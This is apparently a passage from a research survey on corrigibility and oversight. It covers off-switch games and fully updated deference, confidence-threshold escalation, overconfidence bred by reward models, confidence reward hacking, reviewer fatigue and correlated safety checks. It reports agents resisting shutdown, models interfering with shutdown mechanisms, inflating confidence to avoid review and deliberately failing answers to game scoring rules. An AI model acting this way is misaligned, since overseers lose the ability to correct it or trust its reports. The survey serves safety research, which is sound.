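*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The second can happen when the agent's model of human preferences contains an error that learning cannot remove.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how such an error can defeat the off switch. ("Corrigible" describes an AI that accepts correction, and CIRL is a family of games in which an AI learns a person's goal by interacting with them.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

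In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the agent calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty agent is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but either is better than the safe action, so it takes the risk whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average can't exceed −0.6.

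Adding a shutdown option after the first step doesn't help. The agent assumes that people give a wrong order less than 1% of the time. Under its faulty formula, an order to shut down would be wrong for either value of $\theta$, so the agent treats the order as one of these rare mistakes. The agent is uncertain about $\theta$, but the error is in the formula, which it treats as certain.

Carey argues that an off switch exists for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent having a correct prior and reward formula. The example uses an extreme error and an agent that never considers that its code might be wrong. It shows that uncertainty about a goal can fail to produce deference, but not how often this would happen in real systems.

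### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a similar objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference.

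Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this deference with an agent that thinks people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a person rushes to switch it off. This rules out blue paperclips, and the agent has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. If it lets itself be switched off instead, people will pursue what they actually want, which may turn out better than a guess even if they do it imperfectly.

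But the agent can also stay on, find out which goal is right and then pursue it. Suppose full success is worth 1, guessing is worth 0.5, and shutdown might be worth 0.7 because people would achieve 70% of their goal on their own. If learning leads to full success but reduces its value by 0.05, staying on is worth 0.95, so the agent resists shutdown. If people want something that isn't on the agent's list of possible goals, learning will only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

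Yudkowsky adds that deference can end before the agent is certain of its goal, once it no longer expects to learn anything more from people. The first agent in the earlier table has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it is sure that the person will switch it off whatever the action's true value, deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth 1, so it will act alone even though it sees a 31% chance of harm. An agent that foresees reaching this point has a reason to resist shutdown now. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about goals matters only while there is more to learn, but doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection.

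Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent's resistance would be a problem even if it had learned the right goal. An agent that correctly aims at human welfare has no reason to eliminate people. But if it considers that goal settled and sees no corrective value in oversight, it still has an incentive to make people less likely to overrule it. It could do so without harming anyone, by influencing the few people who can stop it. Clark describes an incentive and does not predict what current systems will do.

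### A prior that contains the true values

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to Yudkowsky in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. His main answer was that the agent's prior should not exclude what people really want. An agent would become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility zero probability. With a broader prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Russell also argued that staying on to observe is an action, and the agent would seek approval for it unless it was sure that observing was harmless.

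Russell also allowed for small errors, arguing that if the agent settled on a goal that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. But that 99.9% measures the result of fully pursuing the learned goal. A goal can match people's judgements in 99.9% of ordinary situations and still fail badly under strong optimisation, as reward models do when training leads a policy to the few responses they overrate.

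This reply requires a prior that is difficult to build. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is computationally intractable, so designers would need approximations without serious errors. The agent also needs an accurate model of how people's behaviour reflects their values, because the same order could express a real preference or a mistake.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to write a rule that leads an agent to human values. Even if the rule worked, the agent would be safe only because its goal was right, and if the rule contained an error, people would be unable to correct the agent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement seems to be whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

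### Correction as evidence that the model is wrong

A designer might instead want the agent to treat an attempt to stop it as a sign that its model is wrong. Whether it does so depends on how much probability it has already assigned to that possibility. Suppose the agent with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 thinks people choose wrongly 1% of the time. If a person presses the off switch, the agent's estimate of the probability of harm rises from 0.003% to only 0.3%, so it concludes that the person almost certainly made a mistake.

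Now suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to its whole model being wrong, in which case the action's value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The agent then gains about 0.01 by letting the person decide, even after allowing for the person's mistakes. If the person presses the switch, the agent's probability that the action is harmful rises to 33%, and the action's expected value falls to about −0.65, so the agent prefers to be switched off.

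This only helps if the agent can recognise that the person's behaviour contradicts its model. Carey discusses a proposal from Milli and colleagues (2017), in which the agent follows human orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys people from then on. This would catch many errors, but Carey describes an agent that passes the test even though it mistakes two different actions for the same one. The person always orders the better action, and the agent correctly predicts what looks to it like the same order every time. After the trial, it always carries out the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the agent can pass the test and then ignore every shutdown order.

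### Keeping uncertainty from collapsing

Ordinary learning can also shrink the probability an agent reserves for being wrong. A specific model usually predicts everyday events more precisely than a vague alternative, so it gains probability even if it is wrong about a rare and important case. If ten observations in the example above are each twice as likely under the main model as under the alternative, the reserved probability falls from 1% to about 0.001%, and the agent goes back to overruling people.

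A designer could set a minimum for the reserve. In this example, the agent keeps deferring if the reserve never falls below about 0.5%, asking carries no penalty, and the agent still believes that people's decisions provide information about the error. Without that belief, it could remain uncertain and still see no reason to let people decide.

Too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied an agent's uncertainty in a simulation, it produced the most value on average when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually lowered that value, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. The researchers warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. If the agent's model has a flaw that the designer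 hasn't noticed, the designer can't calculate the right minimum level of uncertainty. A high minimum is safer, but people would have to answer more unnecessary questions.

### Deference as a fixed commitment

The remaining option is to make the agent obey shutdown orders whether or not it expects to benefit. Carey tests this in the sign-error example by hard-coding the agent to shut down on command. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

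The fix fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which people are able to give the order. A faulty agent that expects a large reward from the risky action will then take a route around the off switch. Carey considers two ways to change this incentive:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the agent stop, but a working agent will seek the reward too, so it does nothing useful.
- A payment equal to whatever the agent would have earned by continuing makes it indifferent to shutdown. It will still avoid the switch if doing so brings even a slight benefit, such as the chance to reuse the switch's parts.

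Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict order of priorities in their later paper. Obeying a shutdown instruction comes first, and the task matters only when choosing between options that obey it equally well. The agent must also prefer to stop when told to stop and to continue when told to continue. They acknowledge that this is hard to learn from preference data.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals, with deference first and the task last. One is to preserve people's access to the switch, which addresses the agent's incentive to avoid it. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game that Garber and colleagues study.

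Under a strict priority, an agent must always choose the option with the lowest chance of disobedience, even if it has to give up its whole task to reduce that chance by one in a billion. A large but finite penalty for disobedience avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if completing the task is worth 1 and disobeying is worth -100, the agent will accept up to a 1% chance of disobeying to complete it. Because the agent relies on its own estimate of that chance, it may take more risk than its designers intended if it is overconfident.

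Telling a model to allow shutdown is not enough to create such a commitment. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority.

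Carey favours a small, separate shutdown module that can override the agent and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The agent must have no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to preserve it, even if the agent's goal or prior is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one. A fixed commitment to obey also gives up the flexibility that made calculated deference attractive, because the agent would follow a mistaken shutdown order as readily as a correct one. In the self-driving car example, designers would have to decide in advance that the toddler has no authority to stop the car.

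## Escalation triggered by a system's own confidence

Even an agent that always obeys a shutdown order needs a rule for when to consult people, because nobody can watch every decision. Under one common rule, the system reports a confidence $c$ in each decision, acts if $c$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise passes the decision to a stronger model or a person. This is simpler than the off-switch game, where the agent works out what it would gain by asking, but it has a similar weakness, because a mistake made with high confidence never reaches anyone who could correct it.

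### Errors above the cut-off

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and asks a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. It reports 95% confidence in 800 decisions and 60% in the other 200, and it is right that often in each group. It makes 40 errors among the 800 and 80 among the 200. A perfect reviewer corrects the 80 errors but never sees the other 40, because the agent didn't ask about those decisions.

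Now suppose training inflates the agent's confidence without changing its decisions, so that the agent also reports 95% confidence in 150 of the 200 doubtful ones.

| | Calibrated confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made alone | 800 | 950 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 100 |
| Decisions sent to a person | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the person corrects | 80 | 20 |

The error rate among decisions the agent makes alone has risen from 5% to 10.5%, but only a check of those decisions would show it. Anyone watching only the escalations would see an improvement, because the agent asks a quarter as often and the reviewer still finds errors in 40% of the escalated cases.

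Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because the 150 doubtful decisions now have the same reported confidence as the 800 better ones. If training had only shifted the numbers, say from 95% to 99% and from 60% to 92%, a cut-off of 95% would restore the original split. So a cut-off works only if the agent reports lower confidence for decisions that are more likely to be wrong, and calibration doesn't guarantee that. An agent that reports 88% for all 1,000 decisions and gets 880 right is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its 120 errors from the rest.

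### A second look by the same judge

The cheapest form of escalation is to have the same model think for longer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a judge that works this way:

1. The judge reads a question and two responses, then outputs a single token, A or B, as its initial verdict.
2. The program measures confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two tokens:

$$c(x) = \big|\log P(\mathrm{A} \mid x) - \log P(\mathrm{B} \mid x)\big|$$

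3. If $c(x)$ is at least $\tau$, the initial verdict stands.
4. Otherwise the judge writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict.

The default cut-off is 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for one of the verdicts. On the training data, the base model's errors were concentrated at low confidence, and its accuracy rose steadily as the gap widened.

A judge could learn to repeat its initial verdict after every reflection. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues trained their judge on each comparison twice, once with A forced as the initial verdict and once with B, and rewarded only the final verdict. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting 14-billion-parameter judge on three standard tests.

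| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflects when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

The version that always reflects achieved the paper's headline figure of 82.9%. The threshold version keeps about 70% of the gain from reflection while writing far less text. It loses the remaining 1.8 points, on net, by not reflecting on confident verdicts. The forced verdicts may matter less than the paper suggests, since a judge trained without them, but with twice as many samples, averaged 82.7% when it always reflected.

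For a reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap $c(x)$ is the difference between the two scores. As in the goblin example, a large enough scoring error therefore pushes the gap above the cut-off, and the system doesn't escalate the comparison for review.

### Routing to a stronger judge

A model that checks its own judgment may also repeat its original mistake. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead send comparisons the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger language model that reasons before it answers. On a set of hard comparisons where style can mislead a judge, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. But reasoning models are too slow and expensive to judge every response during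 training.

Xu and colleagues decide which comparisons to send with a reading that depends on distance from the training data:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ describes the pair of responses, $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training data cover well, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The uncertainty estimate is therefore high for unfamiliar pairs, even if the reward model strongly prefers one response. The reward model still decides close calls between familiar responses. Xu and colleagues reason that a better judge can't add much where people disagree, but can help where the reward model lacks data.

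The reward model was less accurate on pairs where its measured uncertainty was higher. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the strong judge worked better than sending the same number of random pairs, both on benchmarks and for policies trained with the resulting rewards. Like other measures of distance from the training data, this one will not trigger escalation to the strong judge when the error comes from a bias the reward model learned from familiar text.

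*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a similar arrangement with JEV, a fast judge that gives a verdict and probabilities but no reasoning. According to a summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with a confidence cut-off of 90%, JEV passed 34% of cases to GPT-6, and the two together kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its cost. JEV struggled with wrong answers that were elaborately written. On pairs designed to mislead by style, it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6, and its confidence was not a reliable sign of when it was wrong.

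The choice of second judge also matters. *JEV-as-a-Judge* cites an earlier comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so they would mostly have confirmed those errors even if JEV had flagged them. Starting with JEV and escalating to those judges saved money but barely beat the best single judge.

A model's stated confidence can even increase with its error. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested an LLM judge on dice with known odds. The judge was almost certain when it had no information, reported almost no confidence when told only that the dice were weighted, and was well calibrated only when it had nearly complete information. Its confidence and error had a positive rank correlation of 0.22, and escalating the low-confidence cases worked no better than escalating cases at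 random. The researchers consider dice a poor setting for measuring the gains from escalation, so the result is mainly a warning about asking a model to state its confidence as a number.

*SCOPE* (2026) replaces trust in the raw confidence with a statistical guarantee. It has the judge compare each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first response, and chooses a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a set limit. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning new cases and the cases used to set the cut-off could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. A policy trained against the judge would violate this assumption, because it produces more and more of the responses the judge overrates.

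### Two thresholds and a human reviewer

When a person is the reviewer, the question becomes how to spend a limited number of reviews. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use two thresholds. Applied to an agent, $p$ could be its estimate of the probability that a proposed action is acceptable. The agent rejects the action if $p$ is below a lower threshold $\tau_l$, carries it out if $p$ is at least an upper threshold $\tau_u$, and asks a person in between. The expected number of errors that nobody reviews is

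$$\sum_{p_i \ge \tau_u} (1 - p_i) \;+\; \sum_{p_i < \tau_l} p_i$$

The first sum counts unacceptable actions that the agent carries out, and the second counts acceptable ones that it rejects.

Without a review, the agent would choose the likelier option and be wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. A perfect reviewer removes that error, so the value of a review equals this probability, which is greatest at $p = 0.5$. A developer who wants the most correct decisions should therefore use reviews on the cases nearest to that point. Other goals change which cases to review. For example, if one kind of error is much worse than the other, more of the reviews should go to cases where that error is possible.

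The framework assumes that $p$ is perfectly calibrated and that the reviewer is never wrong. Suppose an agent reports 97% for an action whose true probability of being acceptable is 60%. Reviewing it is worth 0.40, but the formula gives 0.03. The reviewer would first check an action correctly reported at 70%, although reviewing that one is worth only 0.30.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with scores bunched near 0 and 1, as in their own record-matching system, and found diminishing returns from widening the review band. That makes sense if the classifier is well calibrated. But an overconfident classifier would produce the same bunching, so a developer looking only at the scores could conclude in both cases that more review isn't worthwhile.

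### Reward models that favour confident wording

Training with human feedback can make models state higher confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Preference-trained models gave mostly high ratings, while the versions from before that training used more of the scale.

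To find out why, Leng and colleagues attached random confidence ratings to the responses in RewardBench, which pairs each preferred response with a rejected one. They then checked which version the reward model ArmoRM scored higher.

| Comparison | Share in which ArmoRM scored the first higher |
|---|---|
| Preferred response vs rejected response, no ratings | 92% |
| Preferred response with high rating vs the same response with low rating | 97% |
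| Rejected response with high rating vs the same response with low rating | 87% |
| Rejected response with high rating vs preferred response with low rating | 59% |

Adding the rating reversed many of the model's judgements about quality. A second model, trained by direct preference optimisation, had a weaker form of the same bias. It favoured the response with the high rating in about 60% of comparisons between otherwise identical responses.

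A policy can exploit this bias easily, because it can change its stated rating without changing its answer. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for a high rating, and the policy initially gives high and low ratings equally often. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a high rating by $e^5$, or about 148. It then gives a low rating less than 1% of the time, so an escalation rule based on these ratings would almost never trigger.

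Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to favour high ratings on preferred responses and low ratings on rejected ones. The other removes the rating $s$ from the response, scores what is left as $\hat r$, and compares it with a running average of past scores, $\bar r$:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A high rating $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the reward for an above-average response and lowers it for a below-average one. Both remedies reduced calibration error compared with standard training while keeping accuracy similar. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first remedy reduced one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

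Neither remedy needs extra labels from people, but this makes the second one circular. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, so that $\hat r - \bar r$ is 1 when it should be 0, a confidence rating of 0.9 gets 1.6 points more than a rating of 0.1. The policy then learns to be most confident in the responses that the reward model overrates, and an escalation rule based on that confidence would let them through. The formula is also linear in $s$, so the best rating is always 0 or 1, even when 0.7 would be accurate.

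### Abstention after training for correctness

Rewarding correct answers avoids the reward model's bias toward confident wording, but it favors guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of stated confidence, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" earns 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the result in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, using questions about a set of supplied documents. They had removed one or both of the relevant documents for two-thirds of the questions. AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

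| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, before training | 30.1% | 76.4% | 0.74 | 22.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, after | 39.8% | 98.4% | 0.52 | 0.25% |
| Qwen 3 4B, before training | 31.5% | 74.9% | 0.76 | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B, after | 43.7% | 81.4% | 0.74 | 2.75% |

Gemma and Qwen both became more accurate after training and almost stopped abstaining. A language model judged which answers counted as abstentions. With a second model as judge, the abstention rates before training were higher, but they collapsed in the same way. Training damaged Gemma's confidence much more than Qwen's. On questions with both relevant documents missing, Gemma's answers were right 17% of the time after training, with an average confidence of 98%. A cut-off of 90% would have let through at least about 80% of those answers. Qwen's confidence still ranked its answers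 almost as well as before, so a higher cut-off could recover some of the lost escalations. Training that rewards self-certainty directly would presumably do more harm to this signal.

### Scoring rules and how models exploit them

The natural reply is to reward honest confidence as well. Tan and colleagues study rewards that pay $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

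$$p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

The reward is a proper scoring rule if this expression is greatest at $c = p$. The best-known example, the Brier score, charges the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Adding it to a reward of 1 for a right answer, with a weight of $k$, gives

$$f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -k\,c^2$$

For any positive $k$, a model maximizes its expected score for a given answer by reporting its confidence honestly, but it also chooses the answer. At $k = 2$, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of $-0.12$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better on average whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is below one half. At $k = 1$, an honest attempt has an expected score of $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so trying is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

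Tan and colleagues call the deliberate failures confidence reward hacking, and they prove exactly which rewards never favour it:

$$c\,f'(c) + (1-c)\,g'(c) = 0, \qquad f'(c) \ge 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. The third requires that, when confidence is zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. At $k = 2$ the right answer would earn −1 and the wrong one 0, so the reward violates this condition.

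Real training followed the theory fairly closely. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the same kind of questions, sorted by how many relevant documents were missing.

| Reward | None missing | One missing | Both missing | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.53 |
| Brier, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.75 |
| Brier, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.89 |

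At $k = 2$, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easiest questions and by more than half on the hardest. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The confidence figures looked better than before, because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer can correctly report low confidence in it. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set the model got almost everything wrong.

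For escalation, this kind of gaming is less dangerous than overconfidence, since an answer with zero confidence goes to a person. But it wastes the reviewer's time on questions the model could have answered. It also means good calibration figures alone don't show that the training worked.

The reward with $k = 1$ worked much better, but not perfectly. Gemma was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 35.9% and an accuracy of 41.9%. Qwen 3 4B was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 56.8% and an accuracy of 41.7%. Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly, but training may not get it to do so.

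Other rewards can also outweigh the penalty for overstating confidence. At $k = 1$, overstating confidence by 10 percentage points lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. If a reward model also adds $0.5c$ for confident wording, the stated confidence that maximizes the total expected reward is $p + 0.25$. The model would then do best by claiming 95% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

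The most basic limit is that someone has to mark the answers. A scoring rule teaches the model to predict whether the grader will accept an answer. If the grader reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model scores best by reporting 100% confidence in it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors can affect the learned confidence, and their theory covers only single answers that are entirely right or wrong. An agent deciding whether to delete a file or send a message seldom gets such a clear mark.

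### The limits of a human reviewer

If confidence is unreliable, developers could raise the cut-off so that the agent asks for review more often. In the 1,000-decision example, a calibrated agent that sends 200 decisions to a reviewer leaves 40 errors unreviewed. If the reviewer catches 95% of the errors in those 200, another 4 remain, for a total of 44. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would leave fewer errors only if the reviewer still caught more than about 63% of the 120 errors, since 48 would remain at 60%.

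Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need approval. The data are 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, which a language model or fixed rules scored for risk. The reviewer is simulated. After $\ell$ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

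where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. Each further review lowers the probability by two percentage points, until after 40 of them the reviewer approves 80% of dangerous actions.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
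| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything did worse than the best setting. In another simulation, a large number of routine requests tired the reviewer enough for a harmful one to get through. A guard that escalated fewer routine actions delayed this failure.

Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve also assumes that reviewers don't recover during breaks, so the safest share would probably differ for reviews spread over several days. There is no agreed standard for which actions are dangerous. One person supplied the reference labels, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately.

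Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to allowing a forbidden action and 1 to escalating any action, safe or forbidden. If every action is one or the other, the guard should allow an action without escalating only when it is more than 98% likely to be safe. A guard that is 99% confident when the true probability is 95% would allow the action, with an expected penalty of 2.5 instead of the 1 for escalating.

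In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that heavy use of agents weakens the skills reviewers need. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. They must also follow plans, tool calls and reasoning that an agent produces faster than anyone can review. Over longer periods, they lose practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation, because improving the system leaves its operator less prepared to take over.

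According to Mitchell and colleagues, people also disengage when a system rarely needs them, which complicates the lesson from Turan's model, where fewer requests always keep the reviewer fresher. An agent that asks for approval twice a year may get a rested reviewer who no longer understands the work. Their remedies include deliberate pauses that make people think before approving, rotating reviewers, and exercises that maintain skill. Their position paper draws largely on studies of other kinds of automation and doesn't establish how often an agent should ask.

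Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For instance, if developers treat approvals as evidence of good behaviour, a tired reviewer's careless approval could train the next model to treat the action as acceptable. The model would then be more confident in that kind of action and less likely to ask about it.

### Confidence in a false premise

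A system can also fail to ask because it is wrong about its situation. In a hypothetical case, testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a set-up mistake has connected it to real systems. The agent sees signs that the systems are real, gives them little weight and carries on with its task without asking.

A confidence threshold could easily fail here. An agent convinced that nothing around it is real has little reason to ask whether an action might do harm, and it could be confident in each step for the same reason. Its initial belief would be reasonable, since it came from the people running the test. The failure would be that contrary evidence changed its behaviour so little. A rule triggered by a drop in the agent's confidence works only if such evidence lowers that confidence.

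## Checks that draw on evidence from outside the loop

An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation needs a check that doesn't depend on that belief, such as a monitor that counts its connections to outside addresses. The value of such a check depends on how rarely it fails at the same time as the agent's own judgement. Suppose two safety barriers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both barriers 0.1% of the time, and that each fails for its own reasons another 0.9% of the time. The probability that both fail becomes

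$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

or 0.11%, which is 11 times as high. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause. Making the second barrier ten times as reliable against its own faults would only reduce the joint failure rate to about 0.10%.

Engineers call the shared fraction of a component's failures its beta factor, which is 10% in this example. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. When failures are rare, the beta factor is close to the correlation between the components' failures. Errors among Kohli's nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, although they weren't rare.

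Searching for high scores makes a shared cause more dangerous. Suppose one response in a hundred fools each check, and a policy samples 1,000 responses. The chance that at least one fools both checks is about 10% if the checks are independent, but 66% with the shared cause.

Designers of physical plants separate protection from control. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a safety system at CERN's ATLAS detector that can shut equipment down independently of routine control. If both systems needed the same computers, one fault could disable them together. Sakharov also describes a fail-safe rule that stops operation when the state of a protection system is uncertain or invalid. A confidence gate applies a similar rule, but a confident mistake doesn't trigger the gate.

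### Techniques that fail for the same reasons

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment research. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and any one of them can prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they always coincide. To find out how much the failures of real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. These include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned early in training, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

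The techniques that are easiest to adopt also share the most failure conditions. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, have five of the seven failure conditions in common. In Dung and Mai's analysis, every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats AI feedback, so adding AI feedback to human feedback doesn't protect against any of them.

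Other pairs, such as debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and modifies concepts in a model's internal activations. The only condition in the table that clearly defeats both is a model generalising dangerously from its alignment training.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on theoretical judgements. Its yes-or-no table also doesn't show how often two techniques would fail together. For example, two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different deceptive models. The table is most useful for ruling out combinations that add little protection.

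### A verifier that gates the other rewards

A program that compares an answer with a known solution is one of the most independent checks, because it isn't trained on preference data. But developers can weaken it by combining it with other rewards. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with one reward for correct answers and another for answers shorter than 200 tokens. When they added the two rewards, the models ended up giving bare guesses of about nine tokens.

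Reducing the weight on the second reward often only delayed the collapse, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, after subtracting the mean. Suppose none of eight answers to a hard question is correct, two are short, and brevity has weight $w$. The two short answers earn $w$ and the others earn nothing. The mean is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation is $0.43w$, so each short answer has an advantage of 1.73 however small $w$ is.

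Trust-Anchored Gating gives credit for the other rewards only when an anchor reward is satisfied. Write $R_a$ for the anchor, $R_k$ for the other rewards and $\lambda_k$ for their weights. The combined reward is

$$R_a\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With brevity as the only other reward and $\lambda = 1$, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The table shows the share of test problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts.

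| Additional reward | Correctness only | Rewards added | Trust-Anchored Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 63.4% | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Negative numbers as answers | 63.4% | 4.1% | 63.2% |
| Fast programs | 59.3% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Programs that exit at once | 59.3% | 10.8% | 58.5% |

In the first task, the gate cost about five points of accuracy but made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone.

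Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor. They train a copy of the model on each reward separately for 300 steps and pick the reward that moved its copy the least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an easily exploited reward pulls a model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. In their tests on the two Qwen models, the other rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the rule always chose correctness.

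The calculation has to average over the trained copy's responses. When Li and colleagues averaged over the original model's responses instead, brevity appeared to affect Qwen3-4B less than correctness did, because the original model almost never produced the short guesses.

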